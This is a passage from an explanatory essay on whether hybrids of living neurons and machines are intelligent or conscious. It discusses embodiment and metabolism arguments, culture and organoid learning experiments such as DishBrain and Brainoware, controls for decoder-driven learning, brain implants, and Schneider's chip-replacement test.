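The argument works only if having a body is purely an advantage. The mouse's behaviour was a problem because it had nothing to do with the needs of an animal that already had its own life, whereas a culture has no earlier way of life for training to override. If neurons developed in contact with a robot from the start, their connections might organise themselves around its signals, as a baby's visual cortex does around signals from the eyes. Warwick and colleagues hoped for something like this because they suspected that cultures develop abnormally without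 sensory input.

Nasuto and Bishop can fairly answer that a culture has no needs for its behaviour to serve. But their answer depends on the culture's lack of a body, so the comparison with the mouse adds little.

The Reading robot is also an odd example of imposed training, because its builders hardly trained it. They searched for a connection that the neurons had already made and used it to control the robot. They did impose an interpretation, by deciding that a spike at one electrode meant "turn right".

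### Systems that make themselves

Nasuto and Bishop think a body must do more than carry sensors. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", to name what they saw as the defining feature of living things. A cell continually rebuilds its own parts, including the machinery that does the rebuilding. By contrast, engineers build and repair the robots that make cars.

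Nasuto and colleagues connect this with the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke's distinction between strong and weak embodiment. A system is weakly embodied if engineers have simply attached sensors and motors to its controller. It is strongly embodied if its materials, structure and control processes all produce and sustain one another, as they do in a mouse. The Reading robot is only weakly embodied, even though its neurons are alive, because the neurons don't make or repair the wheels and the wheels don't help sustain the neurons.

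However, each neuron in the dish is autopoietic. It makes its own proteins, repairs its own membrane and dies if it can't. Since only the machine as a whole doesn't make itself, critics need to explain why the whole machine would have to. A plausible explanation is that a neuron's needs have nothing to do with walls, so its self-maintenance can't make a wall matter to the robot.

Another wall-avoiding robot, described in *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), complicates this. It rolled forward while its output neurons were silent, then slowed down and reversed as they fired more. Its sensors controlled how often the culture received electrical stimulation. Cultured networks tend to learn actions that stop such stimulation, and when no action could stop it, the neurons responded to it less. The researchers interpret this as the network drawing its own boundary between the inputs it can control and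 those it can't.

The tendency to avoid stimulation came from the tissue, since nobody had to add a reward or punishment. This tendency is a better candidate for a goal of the system's own than anything in the Reading experiment. But it is autopoiesis only in a loose sense, because the network regulates its inputs and doesn't produce its own parts.

### Metabolism as the missing ingredient

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, make self-production a condition of consciousness as well as understanding. They first claim that computation depends on an observer. For example, an electronic component with two inputs might output 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Nothing in the component settles which function it computes, because that depends on which voltage an observer takes to mean "true". If 5 volts means "true", the component computes AND, because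 the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", it computes OR, because the output is true when either input is.

Whether someone has a toothache doesn't depend on anyone's choice of labels, so Bishop and Nasuto conclude that consciousness can't consist in computation and must consist in something physical that exists however people describe it. They think this is a metabolism organised so that the system maintains itself. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat, not because a programmer made it matter.

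The step to metabolism is the weakest part of the argument, because many other physical properties don't depend on an observer either. Phi is supposed to be one of them. Integrated information theorists can agree that computation isn't enough for consciousness without giving metabolism any special role.

Bishop and Nasuto specify which systems qualify by using the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's idea of closure to efficient causation. An efficient cause here is whatever makes something, such as an enzyme that assembles a molecule. A system is closed if it produces all of its own efficient causes. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that closure is all or nothing, and Bishop and Nasuto infer that engineers could never reach it by adding more mechanical parts. But the proof is about a mathematical model of organisms, so it can't show that real organisms fit the model exactly or that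 consciousness depends on closure.

Bishop and Nasuto also describe consciousness as an intrinsic property of life. Taken literally, this would make bacteria conscious, along with each of the 100,000 neurons in the Reading culture. This would be awkward for them because they criticise functionalism for implying that even rocks are conscious. If metabolism is only one of the requirements for consciousness, they need to say what the others are.

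One of their examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when touched but gradually stops responding to repeated taps. It learns by chemically modifying its receptors. This is a good example of simple intelligence without a brain, but it doesn't show whether *Stentor* feels the taps.

### The robot as evidence

Bishop and Nasuto call the Reading experiment a *reductio*, a refutation that derives something false or absurd from an assumption. The assumption here is that adding living tissue to a computer is enough to produce a mind. If living neurons were enough, the Reading robot would have had a mind, but it showed no sign of understanding or agency. Bishop and Nasuto say the robot lacked "the right kind of whole-system metabolic organisation".

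Few people would defend the assumption in that form, since a person in a dreamless sleep has plenty of living neurons. The claim about what was missing is more interesting, but the experiment can't support it, because the robot differed from a rat in many other ways. A rat has around 200 million neurons. The Reading team destroyed the layers and connections of the cortex when it separated the cells, and the culture had no other brain regions. The robot could sense only its distance from a wall. Any of these differences could explain why the robot did so little.

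Size can't be the whole explanation, because a fruit fly has only about 140,000 neurons and can fly, find food, court a mate and remember smells. Bishop and Nasuto could point out that a fly also has a living body to look after, but its neurons also have highly organised connections that evolved, so comparing it with the culture doesn't separate the two explanations.

The robot's behaviour is also poor evidence that it understood nothing. Nasuto and colleagues hold that the right behaviour doesn't guarantee understanding, but that understanding does lead to the right behaviour. In their example, someone who understands a joke may find it funny and laugh. The second claim is reasonable for people, who can show what they have understood in many ways, but much less reasonable for a system whose only available response is to turn right.

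A better experiment would give matched cultures the same robot and the same training, and vary only their glucose supply. Half would get glucose on a fixed schedule, and the other half would get an amount that depended on their activity. If only the second group began to behave flexibly, that would suggest that metabolism matters for intelligence, though it would take a separate argument to show that it matters for consciousness.

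### What functionalists say

Functionalists deny that a mind needs a metabolism. In their view, hunger is whatever state directs an animal's attention to food, makes it search and stops when it has eaten, so a machine could have a state with the same effects without digesting anything. Robert Rupert raises a related objection in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, arguing that appeals to bodily processes make no progress on the hard problem of explaining why any physical process comes with experience.

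Ryota Kanai, another of Bishop and Nasuto's opponents, rejects the argument about labels because the voltages in a circuit affect one another whatever anyone calls them. Kanai proposes that consciousness depends on this causal organisation. Bishop and Nasuto reply that "the right organisation" is an abstract category, so somebody still has to decide which systems belong to it. But "self-maintaining metabolism" is also an abstract category, with members as different as yeast and whales, so this objection would also count against their own view. Their stronger reply is that two systems could have the same causal organisation while only one had anything to lose. Kanai could accept that and still ask why having something to lose should produce experience.

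Ron Chrisley's reply is more relevant to hybrids. He argues that computation might be part of what makes a system conscious even if it isn't enough by itself, just as a McLaren can help a driver win a Formula One race but doesn't guarantee it. In a hybrid, living tissue could supply the rest. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes alone would produce the consciousness, and that calling some of them computation would add nothing. Even if they are right, the hardware could still take part in those processes. They also accept that a nonbiological system could be conscious if it had the right physical dynamics.

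### Organisms and machines

In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), roboticist Joshua Bongard and biologist Michael Levin object to the contrast between organisms and machines that runs through the whole argument. They think the usual distinctions are based on the machines of the last century, and that newer machines have blurred the difference. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin adds that a sharp division leaves people stuck on unanswerable questions about cyborgs and "hybrots", robots driven by living neurons. He puts living and nonliving systems on one spectrum and says that only experiments can show what each can do.

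In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2022) agree with Bishop and Nasuto that what a system computes depends on the observer, but they don't see this as a problem. They think the same piece of tissue can compute several things at once, and that observers should choose whichever description is most useful.

The spectrum makes it hard to dismiss a system merely because engineers built part of it. But it doesn't show that hybrids have minds, since the two ends of a spectrum can be very different. Levin's advice to run experiments also works better for intelligence than for consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure directly.

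*A Matter of Time* (2026), which sets out a theory of agency, suggests a practical test for biobots, small moving structures that researchers build from living cells. The test is whether the living material can repair, reroute or rebuild the links between sensing and acting. The Reading robot does badly on this test. If the neurons near its output electrode had died, the robot would have stopped turning until a person chose a new electrode, even if all the other neurons were healthy.

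A future hybrid might pass. Nasuto and colleagues explicitly limit their 2015 verdict to hybrids "as currently engineered".

### Could a digital controller be a body?

A better hybrid might use a controller like Aur's, which would monitor growing tissue and supply what it needed. The controller could raise the glucose in the culture's fluid when the neurons worked harder, and adjust the oxygen and acidity in a similar way, so that the vat responded to the tissue instead of running on a schedule.

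Cosmelli and Thompson would probably regard this as a start. They don't require a biological body, and even consider replacing all the brain's blood vessels with a synthetic device. But they would also want the tissue to have some control over its own supply, and the system as a whole to control how it senses and acts. A culture of cortical neurons lacks the brain regions that normally raise blood sugar, so software would have to deliver glucose in response to certain neural spikes.

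The glucose label differs from "turn right" because it affects the neurons themselves, although a programmer seems to have imposed it too. Swapping the labels for left and right would change how the robot moved without harming the neurons, but swapping those for more glucose and less glucose could starve them. Engineers could make the robot's behaviour matter to the neurons too, by releasing glucose only when the robot reached a certain part of its pen. Getting there would then have consequences for the tissue, as finding food does for an animal.

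Cosmelli and Thompson would have to either accept this system as a very simple body or name a further requirement. They could still deny that it was conscious, because a culture has nothing like the brainstem circuits that monitor a body. If a whole brain replaced the culture, they would have to count the hardware as part of what was conscious, because they attribute consciousness to the brain and its life support together. The pump and the glucose sensor would then be part of the mind's physical basis, even if they played no part in processing thoughts.

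Yale researchers have already built life support for a brain outside a body. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues reported pumping an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains of pigs that had died four hours earlier, which restored circulation and some cell functions for several hours. The fluid contained drugs that suppress neuron firing. The team found no organised activity across the brain, and had planned to give an anaesthetic if any appeared.

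Bishop and Nasuto's definition of strong embodiment excludes the controller, because the neurons didn't make the pump and can't repair it. But at one point they allow for systems that are "functionally equivalent to metabolically active systems". If functional equivalence is enough, a good controller could qualify, and they would have conceded much of what functionalists want.

If it isn't enough, they have to explain patients who rely on machines. Many people with type 1 diabetes use a pump that adjusts their insulin as their glucose changes. If doctors gave one of these patients an artificial kidney, then a heart, then lungs, until machines did everything for the brain that the rest of the body used to do, the patient would presumably stay conscious as long as the brain kept getting what it needed. This is Chalmers's replacement argument with organs in place of neurons. Cosmelli and Thompson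 can agree, because the machines would have become a substitute body. But closure is supposed to be all or nothing, and as soon as the patient got the first device, their body depended on a part it hadn't made.

Bishop and Nasuto could say that the remaining living tissue was still closed and that the machines only assisted it. They would then need to explain why a brain with machines for organs could qualify when a culture with a good controller could not. An obvious answer would be the brain's size and structure, but their account of the Reading robot left out those differences.

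Functionalists can treat the controller like a hospital drip, as something that keeps the tissue alive without being part of its mind. But the effects of the controller's readings could still matter to them. Suppose falling glucose produced a state that interrupted the robot's other activities and sent it looking for more. That state would play part of the role of hunger, so functionalists would have to say that it brought the system closer to being hungry. They would also have to say that the state would bring it just as close if the glucose were only a number in a program.

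## Whether hybrids have shown intelligence

It is easy to measure whether a robot that looks for glucose gets better at finding it, though nobody knows how to find out whether the robot feels hungry. It is harder to tell which part of a hybrid improved, because its score can rise from changes in the tissue, the software, or both.

*An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* explains that almost any electrical stimulation strengthens some connections in a culture and weakens others. Producing a useful change is harder. In 2001, Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom did it by stimulating cultured rat neurons until a chosen response appeared, then stopping. The pulses kept disturbing the network's connections until it gave the right response, and stopping them left the successful connections in place.

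### A culture that learned to steer

Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008), in *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network*, trained cultures of cortical neurons to move an animat in whichever direction the researchers chose. Bakkum (2007) describes the procedure in a doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Embodied Dissociated Cortical Cultures*. Every six seconds, a computer stimulated one electrode and recorded the culture's response for a tenth of a second. It then calculated the response's centre of activity, which is like a centre of mass with spikes in place of weights:

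CA = Σ(N_e × W_e) / Σ N_e

Here N_e is the number of spikes at electrode e, and W_e is the electrode's position. If one electrode records three spikes and another, a millimetre to its right, records one, the centre lies a quarter of a millimetre to the right of the first. The computer converted the centre's position into a small step by the animat.

If the step was within 30 degrees of the chosen direction, the culture got background pulses in a shuffled order. Otherwise the computer gave it one of 100 training patterns, each a sequence of six pulses. Every pattern started with a 1 per cent chance of selection. When a pattern improved the next movement, the computer multiplied its chance by 1.5, and when a pattern made things worse, the computer halved it. (It then rescaled all the chances so that they added up to 100 per cent.)

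Random steps would go the right way one time in six. Bakkum ran 23 two-hour training periods on five cultures. On average, the share of correct steps rose to 2.88 times its starting level, and training produced the desired movement in 18 of the 23 periods. The change in the network lasted about 80 minutes after training ended.

The best evidence that feedback mattered is that the cultures learned almost nothing when the pulses were replayed without it. About a day later, the computer gave each culture the same sequence of pulses again, regardless of what the animat did. The share of correct steps rose only to 1.24 times its starting level, and the animat went the right way in four of 23 periods, about as often as chance would predict.

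The conversion from spikes to steps stayed the same throughout each training period, so the improvement must have come from the neurons. But the neurons had no information about where the animat was supposed to go. The goal was in the software, which also searched for pulses that worked, so the culture improved under the software's direction rather than by pursuing a goal of its own.

Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008), in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, gave a simulated network a harder task with sensory input. When they changed what the input meant, the network adapted, and the animat it controlled resumed moving towards its target area. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, lasting changes at the simulated synapses were essential for this. The result makes it plausible that a network can do more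 of the learning itself, but the study used simulated neurons rather than living ones.

### Learning to play Pong

The living neurons in DishBrain received information about the task as well as feedback. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) grew roughly a million cells on each electrode array, using cells from mouse embryos or cells derived from human stem cells. Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position in a simplified game of Pong. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed, and the rate rose from 4 to 40 pulses a second as the ball came closer. Software compared the spikes in two other regions of the array and moved the paddle up or down depending on which region was more active.

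After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture got four seconds of pulses at random times from random electrodes, and then the ball set off again in a random direction.

Neurons have no obvious reason to prefer one kind of pulse to the other. Kagan and colleagues based the design on the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper. According to the theory, any system that stays distinct from its surroundings tends to keep its inputs unsurprising. The surprise of a signal s is −log p(s), where p(s) is the signal's probability under the system's internal model. If the next pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its surprise is 3 bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. If all eight electrodes are certain to pulse together, the surprise is zero.

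A system can't calculate its surprise directly, so in Friston's theory it minimises another quantity, variational free energy:

F = −log p(s) + D

D measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of the signal are from the best beliefs its model allows. A belief here is just a state of the network that stands for something outside it. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The system can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting so that its inputs become more predictable. In DishBrain, the network could avoid random pulses only by hitting the ball.

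The team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions, including controls. Rallies got longer with both mouse and human neurons, but not with chips that held only fluid, software that moved the paddle at random, or cultures that moved the paddle but got no signals about the ball. Human cultures played worse than the fluid-only chips at first but better by the end.

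The improvement was statistically clear, but the play was still poor. Even late in the session, the human cultures had no more long rallies (more than three hits) than the empty chips did. Kagan and colleagues also found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session.

Another 486 sessions tested the feedback. After a miss, some cultures got silence instead of random pulses, and for others the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only the cultures that got the original feedback improved during a session. This shows that information about the ball wasn't enough for learning, but the amount of stimulation also differed between conditions. Bakkum's replay controls for this difference better, and Kagan and colleagues suggest that future work test stimulation that doesn't depend on the game.

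The evidence for the free energy explanation is mixed. The cultures' firing was more predictable during play than at rest and became less predictable after random pulses, which fits the theory. But silence after a miss made the firing even less predictable than random pulses did, and it produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues describe the results as supportive but not conclusive. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, which doesn't require the culture to have a model of anything. The rapid burst after a hit may stabilise the connections the culture has just used, while random pulses may disrupt them.

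### The dispute over "sentience"

Most of the controversy was about the paper's title. Following earlier work by Friston, Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, but most people use the word to mean the capacity to feel. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists published a response in the same journal, *Neuron*, objecting to the claims of both intelligence and sentience. Kagan and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, defending their use of a defined term and calling for the field to agree on its vocabulary.

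This definition of sentience is misleading. The small learning program that Zhou and colleagues compared with their food-finding cultures would also count as sentient, because it responded to inputs through internal processes that adapted. Calling DishBrain sentient in this sense therefore doesn't show whether it feels anything, though most readers would take the DishBrain paper's title to mean that it does. In *Assembloid learning* (2024), Mencattini, Daprati and colleagues accept that cultures can learn but deny that the findings show sentient behaviour. They suggest that researchers agree on what such words mean for cultures and find other terms for basic abilities such as responding to a stimulus.

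The objection to "intelligence" is weaker, because intelligence doesn't require feeling. DishBrain's cultures got slightly better, for a few minutes, at reaching a goal that the researchers had set.

### When the decoder does the learning

In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues reported that a human brain organoid could help a computer to recognise speech. For their system, Brainoware, they turned 240 recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels into patterns of pulses, delivered these to the organoid and recorded its response. The task was to identify the speaker, although Scimex's *Cyborg brain in a dish can do maths and 'listen'* describes it as recognising different vowel sounds. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy rose from about 51 per cent to 78 per cent with training.

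Conventional hardware, rather than the organoid, named the speaker. In a talk abstract, Guo explains that this hardware handles the input and output, and that the researchers train the output layer, or decoder, to interpret the organoid's activity. For the speech task, the decoder was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each measurement by a weight and uses the total to choose an answer. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* lists several other systems with trained decoders.

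A trained decoder can improve a score even if the tissue never changes. Suppose a culture always responds to sound A with four spikes at the first electrode and one at the second, and to sound B with one spike at the first and three at the second. The decoder multiplies each count by its own weight, adds the results, and answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" otherwise. Both weights start at 1. After a mistake on sound B, the software subtracts B's spike counts from the weights, and after a mistake on sound A, it adds A's counts to them.

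| Weights | Total for A | Total for B | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5 | 4 | A only |
| 0, −2 | −2 | −6 | B only |
| 4, −1 | 15 | 1 | A only |
| 3, −4 | 8 | −9 | Both |

After three corrections, the score has risen from 50 to 100 per cent, but the culture still responds exactly as it did at the start. The culture does contribute, because no decoder could succeed if both sounds produced the same spikes. But many things can respond differently to different inputs. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a bucket of water, which cannot learn, to tell the spoken words "zero" and "one" apart. Motors turned the sounds into ripples, a camera filmed them, and a simple trained program classified the pictures.

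Using a fixed, complicated system in this way is called reservoir computing, and it explains why Brainoware scored 51 per cent before the organoid was trained. Guessing among eight speakers would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, so the decoder was already getting useful information from the untrained organoid. The later rise seems to involve changes in the organoid, because training no longer improved the accuracy when Cai and colleagues used a drug that blocks changes at synapses.

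Brainoware also predicted a chaotic mathematical sequence. Talavera and Ulmann report that after 4 rounds of training it came close to the performance of a conventional neural network, which needed 50 rounds to overtake it. Fitting a simple decoder to a rich response often takes few rounds, whatever produces the response, so this doesn't mean the organoid learned twelve times faster.

Several controls can separate learning in tissue from learning in software:

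- Fix the decoder before training starts. If the score still rises, something other than the decoder has changed.
- Send the input straight to the decoder. If it does just as well, the tissue is adding nothing.
- Replace the culture with a simulation of how it responded before training. If the score rises by the same amount, the tissue didn't need to learn.
- Replay the stimulation regardless of performance, as Bakkum did. If the culture improves anyway, it wasn't learning from the results of its actions.
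- Block changes at synapses with a drug. Learning in the tissue should stop, while the decoder should still be able to learn.
- Stop the training and test again later with the original decoder, to see how long the change lasts.

Researchers also need to test chips without neurons, because electrodes can pick up the stimulation itself, which can look like spikes. In a pilot study, the DishBrain team's method of ignoring such signals failed, so some of the apparent activity that moved the paddle may have been the computer's own pulses. The team fixed this by ignoring all readings from the output regions whenever the computer sent a pulse.

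DishBrain passes the decoder test fairly well. Kagan and colleagues fixed which regions moved the paddle and didn't train a decoder. They did use software to balance the two regions, so that a naturally more active one wouldn't drive the paddle to one side. But balancing alone can't easily explain the improvement, because cultures that got no signals about the ball didn't improve.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

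The most impressive recent result with organoids resembles Bakkum's experiment. In 2026 Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, described mouse organoids that balanced a simulated pole on a moving cart, a standard test for learning programs. Stimulation conveyed the pole's angle, and activity in the organoid pushed the cart left or right. When performance worsened, software delivered training pulses to selected neurons and learned which pulses helped. The organoids reached the team's threshold for good performance in about 46 per cent of training cycles, compared with under 5 per cent when the software picked pulses at random.

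Both groups received stimulation after performing badly, so the comparison with random pulses shows that choosing the right pulses matters. The organoids lost their improvement after about 45 minutes without training. The tissue's learning was therefore real but short-lived, and it relied heavily on software to choose the pulses.

Cultures on Cortical Labs' CL1 have done two very different kinds of task. One was the food-finding task, which is good evidence about the cells because the software stayed fixed. But Zhou and colleagues tried so many combinations of settings that some would beat the controls by luck, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on how well the successful combinations work in fresh cultures.

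The other task, which got far more publicity, was the 1993 shooting game Doom. The independent programmer Sean Cole connected a CL1 to it in 2026. Doom is much harder than Pong, with corridors to explore and enemies to shoot, and the culture played it badly but better than chance. Cole used a learning program both to decide how to turn the game into pulses and to train the decoder that turned spikes into moves. In notes published with the code, he reported that the system learned nothing when he replaced the culture's spikes with random ones or removed them. This shows that the spikes carried information about the game, but not that the neurons learned, because a culture with fixed responses would also carry information, as the water in the bucket did. Replacing the culture with a simulation of its earlier responses would be a better test of whether the neurons learned.

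Neuroscience News reports that researchers at Tohoku University in Japan got networks of living neurons to generate smooth waves that repeated every 4 to 30 seconds, and a chaotic curve called the Lorenz attractor. They used a method called FORCE learning, which continually adjusts the weights of a software decoder and feeds its output back to the neurons. The neurons supply varied activity that the decoder can shape, so most of the learning is in the software. The team still wants to make the waves more stable after training.

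Other experiments look for changes in the tissue's responses. *Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks* describes cultures of mouse neurons that repeatedly received two patterns of stimulation. With training, the responses to the two patterns became easier to distinguish using logistic regression. The training changed the tissue, but the culture didn't have to use the difference between its responses for anything.

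In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Cortical Labs' researchers also compared DishBrain's cultures with standard learning programs that had the same short time to practise, and the cultures did better. The result is interesting because learning from few examples is one of the main reasons to use neurons. But programs can play thousands of games in the time a culture takes to play one, and they keep improving long after twenty minutes. The comparison also used only one type of game, which is a narrow basis for a claim about neurons in general.

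### Implants that predict a brain region's output

An implant's host is usually intelligent already, so the question is whether the device adds to what the host can do. The best-known example is the hippocampal prosthesis that Theodore Berger and colleagues tested in rats in 2011. It uses activity in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, to predict the activity that the next part, CA1, should produce.

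The researchers first recorded spikes from both areas while a healthy rat did a memory task. They then fitted a model to each CA1 neuron. At every moment, the model calculates

w = u + a + ε

where u is the effect of recent spikes from CA3, a is the effect of the CA1 neuron's own recent spikes, and ε is random noise. If w reaches a threshold, the model predicts a spike. The effects in u don't simply add up. Suppose the threshold is 1, a spike from one CA3 neuron adds 0.4 and a spike from another adds 0.3. Neither is enough, and nor are the two together. But if the recordings show that the pair has an extra effect of 0.5 when they fire within a few milliseconds of each other, the total is 1.2 and the model predicts a spike. Once the model is good enough, the device can read CA3 and stimulate CA1 with the predicted pattern.

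In the task, a rat pressed one of two levers, waited for up to 30 seconds and then had to press the other one. The rats did badly when the researchers used a drug to disrupt the hippocampus, but stimulation with the model's patterns restored much of their performance. The stimulation also helped rats that hadn't had the drug.

Robert Hampson and colleagues tried this in 2018 with volunteers who had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The volunteers saw an image and had to pick it out from several others after a delay. Stimulation based on each person's own recordings improved their performance by 37 per cent. In 2024 a related study by Brent Roeder and colleagues used fixed stimulation patterns that stood for categories of image, such as animals or tools. These changed memory in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, with nearly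 two improvements for every decline.

These hybrids remember better than their hosts do alone, which is a practical gain in intelligence. But the model is trained beforehand, and during the task it converts one pattern of spikes into another by a fixed rule. The rat or person still has to use the memory to make a choice.

In the synthetic cerebellum, by contrast, the device itself learns. In a version that Roni Hogri and colleagues described in 2015, a chip received signals from two areas of a rat's brain that normally feed the cerebellum. One signalled a tone, and the other a puff of air to the eye. The chip contained an electronic imitation of a synapse that changed whenever the tone came before the puff. After enough pairings, the chip responded to the tone by stimulating the nerve cells that close the eyelid, and the rat blinked before the puff arrived. When the researchers played the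 tone without the puff, the response faded, as it does in a normal animal.

Unlike the steered rats, which learned what a computer's signals meant, this rat was connected to a chip that learned what its brain's signals predicted. The rat's body produced the blink. The result is best described as a response that the rat and the chip gained together and that neither could have produced alone, although the chip stored what was learned.

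### Requiring both parts to adapt

Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, want to spell out this division of labour. They define intelligence as learning from experience and doing better at a task under changing conditions, and they explicitly leave consciousness out. They reserve the term "biological-hybrid intelligence" for systems that meet three conditions within one closed loop. Activity in the tissue must change something the artificial part has learned, such as its strategy. The artificial part must influence the tissue, through stimulation or the results of its actions. Both must adapt measurably over time because of their interaction.

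Under the test that Barros and colleagues wrote for cultures and organoids, a system doesn't qualify if its decoder is fixed, however well its neurons learn, or if only its software adapts. The test is also useful for comparing implants.

| Hybrid | Did the tissue adapt? | Did the digital part adapt? | Did each adapt to the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakkum's animat | Yes, for about 80 minutes | Yes, it learned which pulses worked | Yes |
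| DishBrain | Yes, within a session | Barely, by balancing two regions | No |
| Brainoware | Probably | Yes, in the decoder | No, the decoder didn't affect the stimulation |
| Pole-balancing organoids | Yes, for less than 45 minutes | Yes, it learned which pulses worked | Yes |
| Hippocampal prosthesis | Not tested | Only before use | No |
| Synthetic cerebellum | No sign of it | Yes, in the chip | No |

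On this reading, the 2008 animat seems to pass a test that most of its better-known successors fail. Its software was very simple, and Barros and colleagues might want more capable software before calling it artificial intelligence, but their conditions set no minimum capability.

They describe three ways the two parts could interact. They could compete, with software generating patterns that are harder and harder for the tissue to adapt to. They could divide the work, so that neurons in a robot respond to slips and bumps while software maintains the map. Or they could depend on each other completely, as when software selects drugs for an organoid that models a patient's disease, and each drug changes how the organoid responds to the next. Stored responses from an earlier run couldn't replace the organoid, because they wouldn't reflect the software's latest selection.

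The framework works well for testing whether two parts are learning together, but it is a poor test of whether a hybrid is intelligent. A hybrid whose neurons learned to drive a car through a fixed decoder would be far more intelligent than Bakkum's animat, but it would still fail the test because the decoder doesn't learn. When both parts adapt, it is also harder to tell which one caused an improvement. Barros and colleagues accept that a better score isn't enough and ask researchers to measure what each part contributes.

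One way to do this would be to swap trained and untrained parts. Suppose an untrained culture with untrained software scores 20 per cent. Training only the culture raises the score to 30 per cent, as does training only the software, but a culture and software that have trained together score 80 per cent. Adding the two separate gains to the original score would give only 40 per cent, so most of the improvement would come from how well the two parts fit each other. The pole-balancing organoids would suit this experiment because they forget quickly. Researchers could train an organoid and its software together, wait for the organoid to forget, and then test it with the trained software.

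If the result came out like that, it would be reasonable to say that the hybrid had learned something neither half had learned. Barros and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that such systems could do things neither part can do alone. They also point out that demonstrations of learning, such as DishBrain's twenty-minute sessions, are far shorter than the time researchers can keep the tissue alive. They propose aiming for 24 hours of continuous work on a task without performance drifting.

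### Learning under anaesthetic

None of these experiments is good evidence of consciousness, because a system can apparently learn without being conscious. Hogri and colleagues anaesthetised the rats in their synthetic cerebellum experiment, so the animals presumably felt nothing, yet the hybrid learned to expect a puff of air and unlearned it when the puffs stopped. Mencattini and colleagues make a similar point about single cells and voice assistants, which adapt to experience without conscious reflection.

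Someone who doubts that cultures are conscious could still be wrong, since some animals that learn are also conscious. But a higher score at Pong shouldn't change their mind. Under functionalism, biological naturalism or integrated information theory, a culture that never learned to hit the ball could meet the standard for consciousness better than one that did.

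## Testing an implant through the experience of its host

A person with a brain implant can describe what they experience, which a culture of brain cells cannot do, and two researchers have proposed tests that rely on such reports. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes replacing small parts of a person's brain with chips and asking whether any experience has gone missing. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, of the University of Tokyo, proposes replacing an entire hemisphere with a device and asking whether the person can see the visual input that goes to it.

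### The chip test

Schneider described her test in the book *Artificial You* (2019). She worried that people who may one day want to move their whole minds onto silicon could end up talking and acting as before while experiencing nothing. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes two reasons for her worry. The first is that carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter for life, so the difference might matter for consciousness too. The second is that brains do a lot of sophisticated work unconsciously, such as working out an object's shape from the light that reaches the eye, so a chip might do all of a brain region's work unconsciously too.

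In the test, doctors temporarily suppress one small region of a person's brain and have a chip do its work. The person then checks carefully whether anything is missing from their experience. If they report a loss, the doctors stop. Otherwise, the chip stays and the doctors move on to the next region. If the doctors replace the whole brain and the person never notices a loss, Schneider would conclude that the chips support consciousness.

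The regions have to be small, so that the person never loses all experience at once and is still there to notice a partial loss. Schneider thinks no real chip will match neurons at the finest scale, so she requires it to do the same job only at a coarser scale, which makes her test more realistic than Chalmers's thought experiment. If a chip fails, the engineers may have built it badly, so only a long run of failures would count against silicon itself. Someone could design a chip to send false signs of experience to the rest of the brain, but Schneider considers this difficult and unlikely.

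### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the people who want this test have no good reason to believe its results. They call the original person r₀ and the all-silicon person rₙ, with r₁, r₂ and so on in between. Their objection goes roughly like this:

1. Schneider doesn't trust rₙ's claim to be conscious, because chips might copy what a brain does, including its talk about experience, without having any experience.
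2. Each chip copies what its region did, and this includes sending signals to whatever parts of the brain judge what the person is experiencing.
3. Those parts therefore get much the same signals as before, whether or not the chip supports experience.
4. So r₁, r₂ and the rest will sincerely report that nothing has changed, whether or not something has.
5. Anyone who distrusts rₙ's report therefore has the same reason to distrust the earlier ones.

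Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with an imaginary "introspection module" that checks on experience by sending queries to other brain regions. Suppose a chip replaces a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. When the module queries it, the chip returns the usual answer, and the person concludes that they are still thirsty. The chip gives that answer because the engineers copied the region well, not because anyone designed it to cheat. Udell and Schwitzgebel don't think the brain has such a module, but they expect the same problem with more realistic accounts of introspection.

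The test's problem remains even if introspection can't be wrong, as some philosophers think, because a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about. On this view, if rₙ experiences nothing, it only looks from the outside as if it is introspecting. Sceptics then couldn't tell from the reports at what stage genuine introspection stopped.

People who already believe that silicon can be conscious don't need the test, and people who doubt it should find the test unconvincing. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an audience problem.

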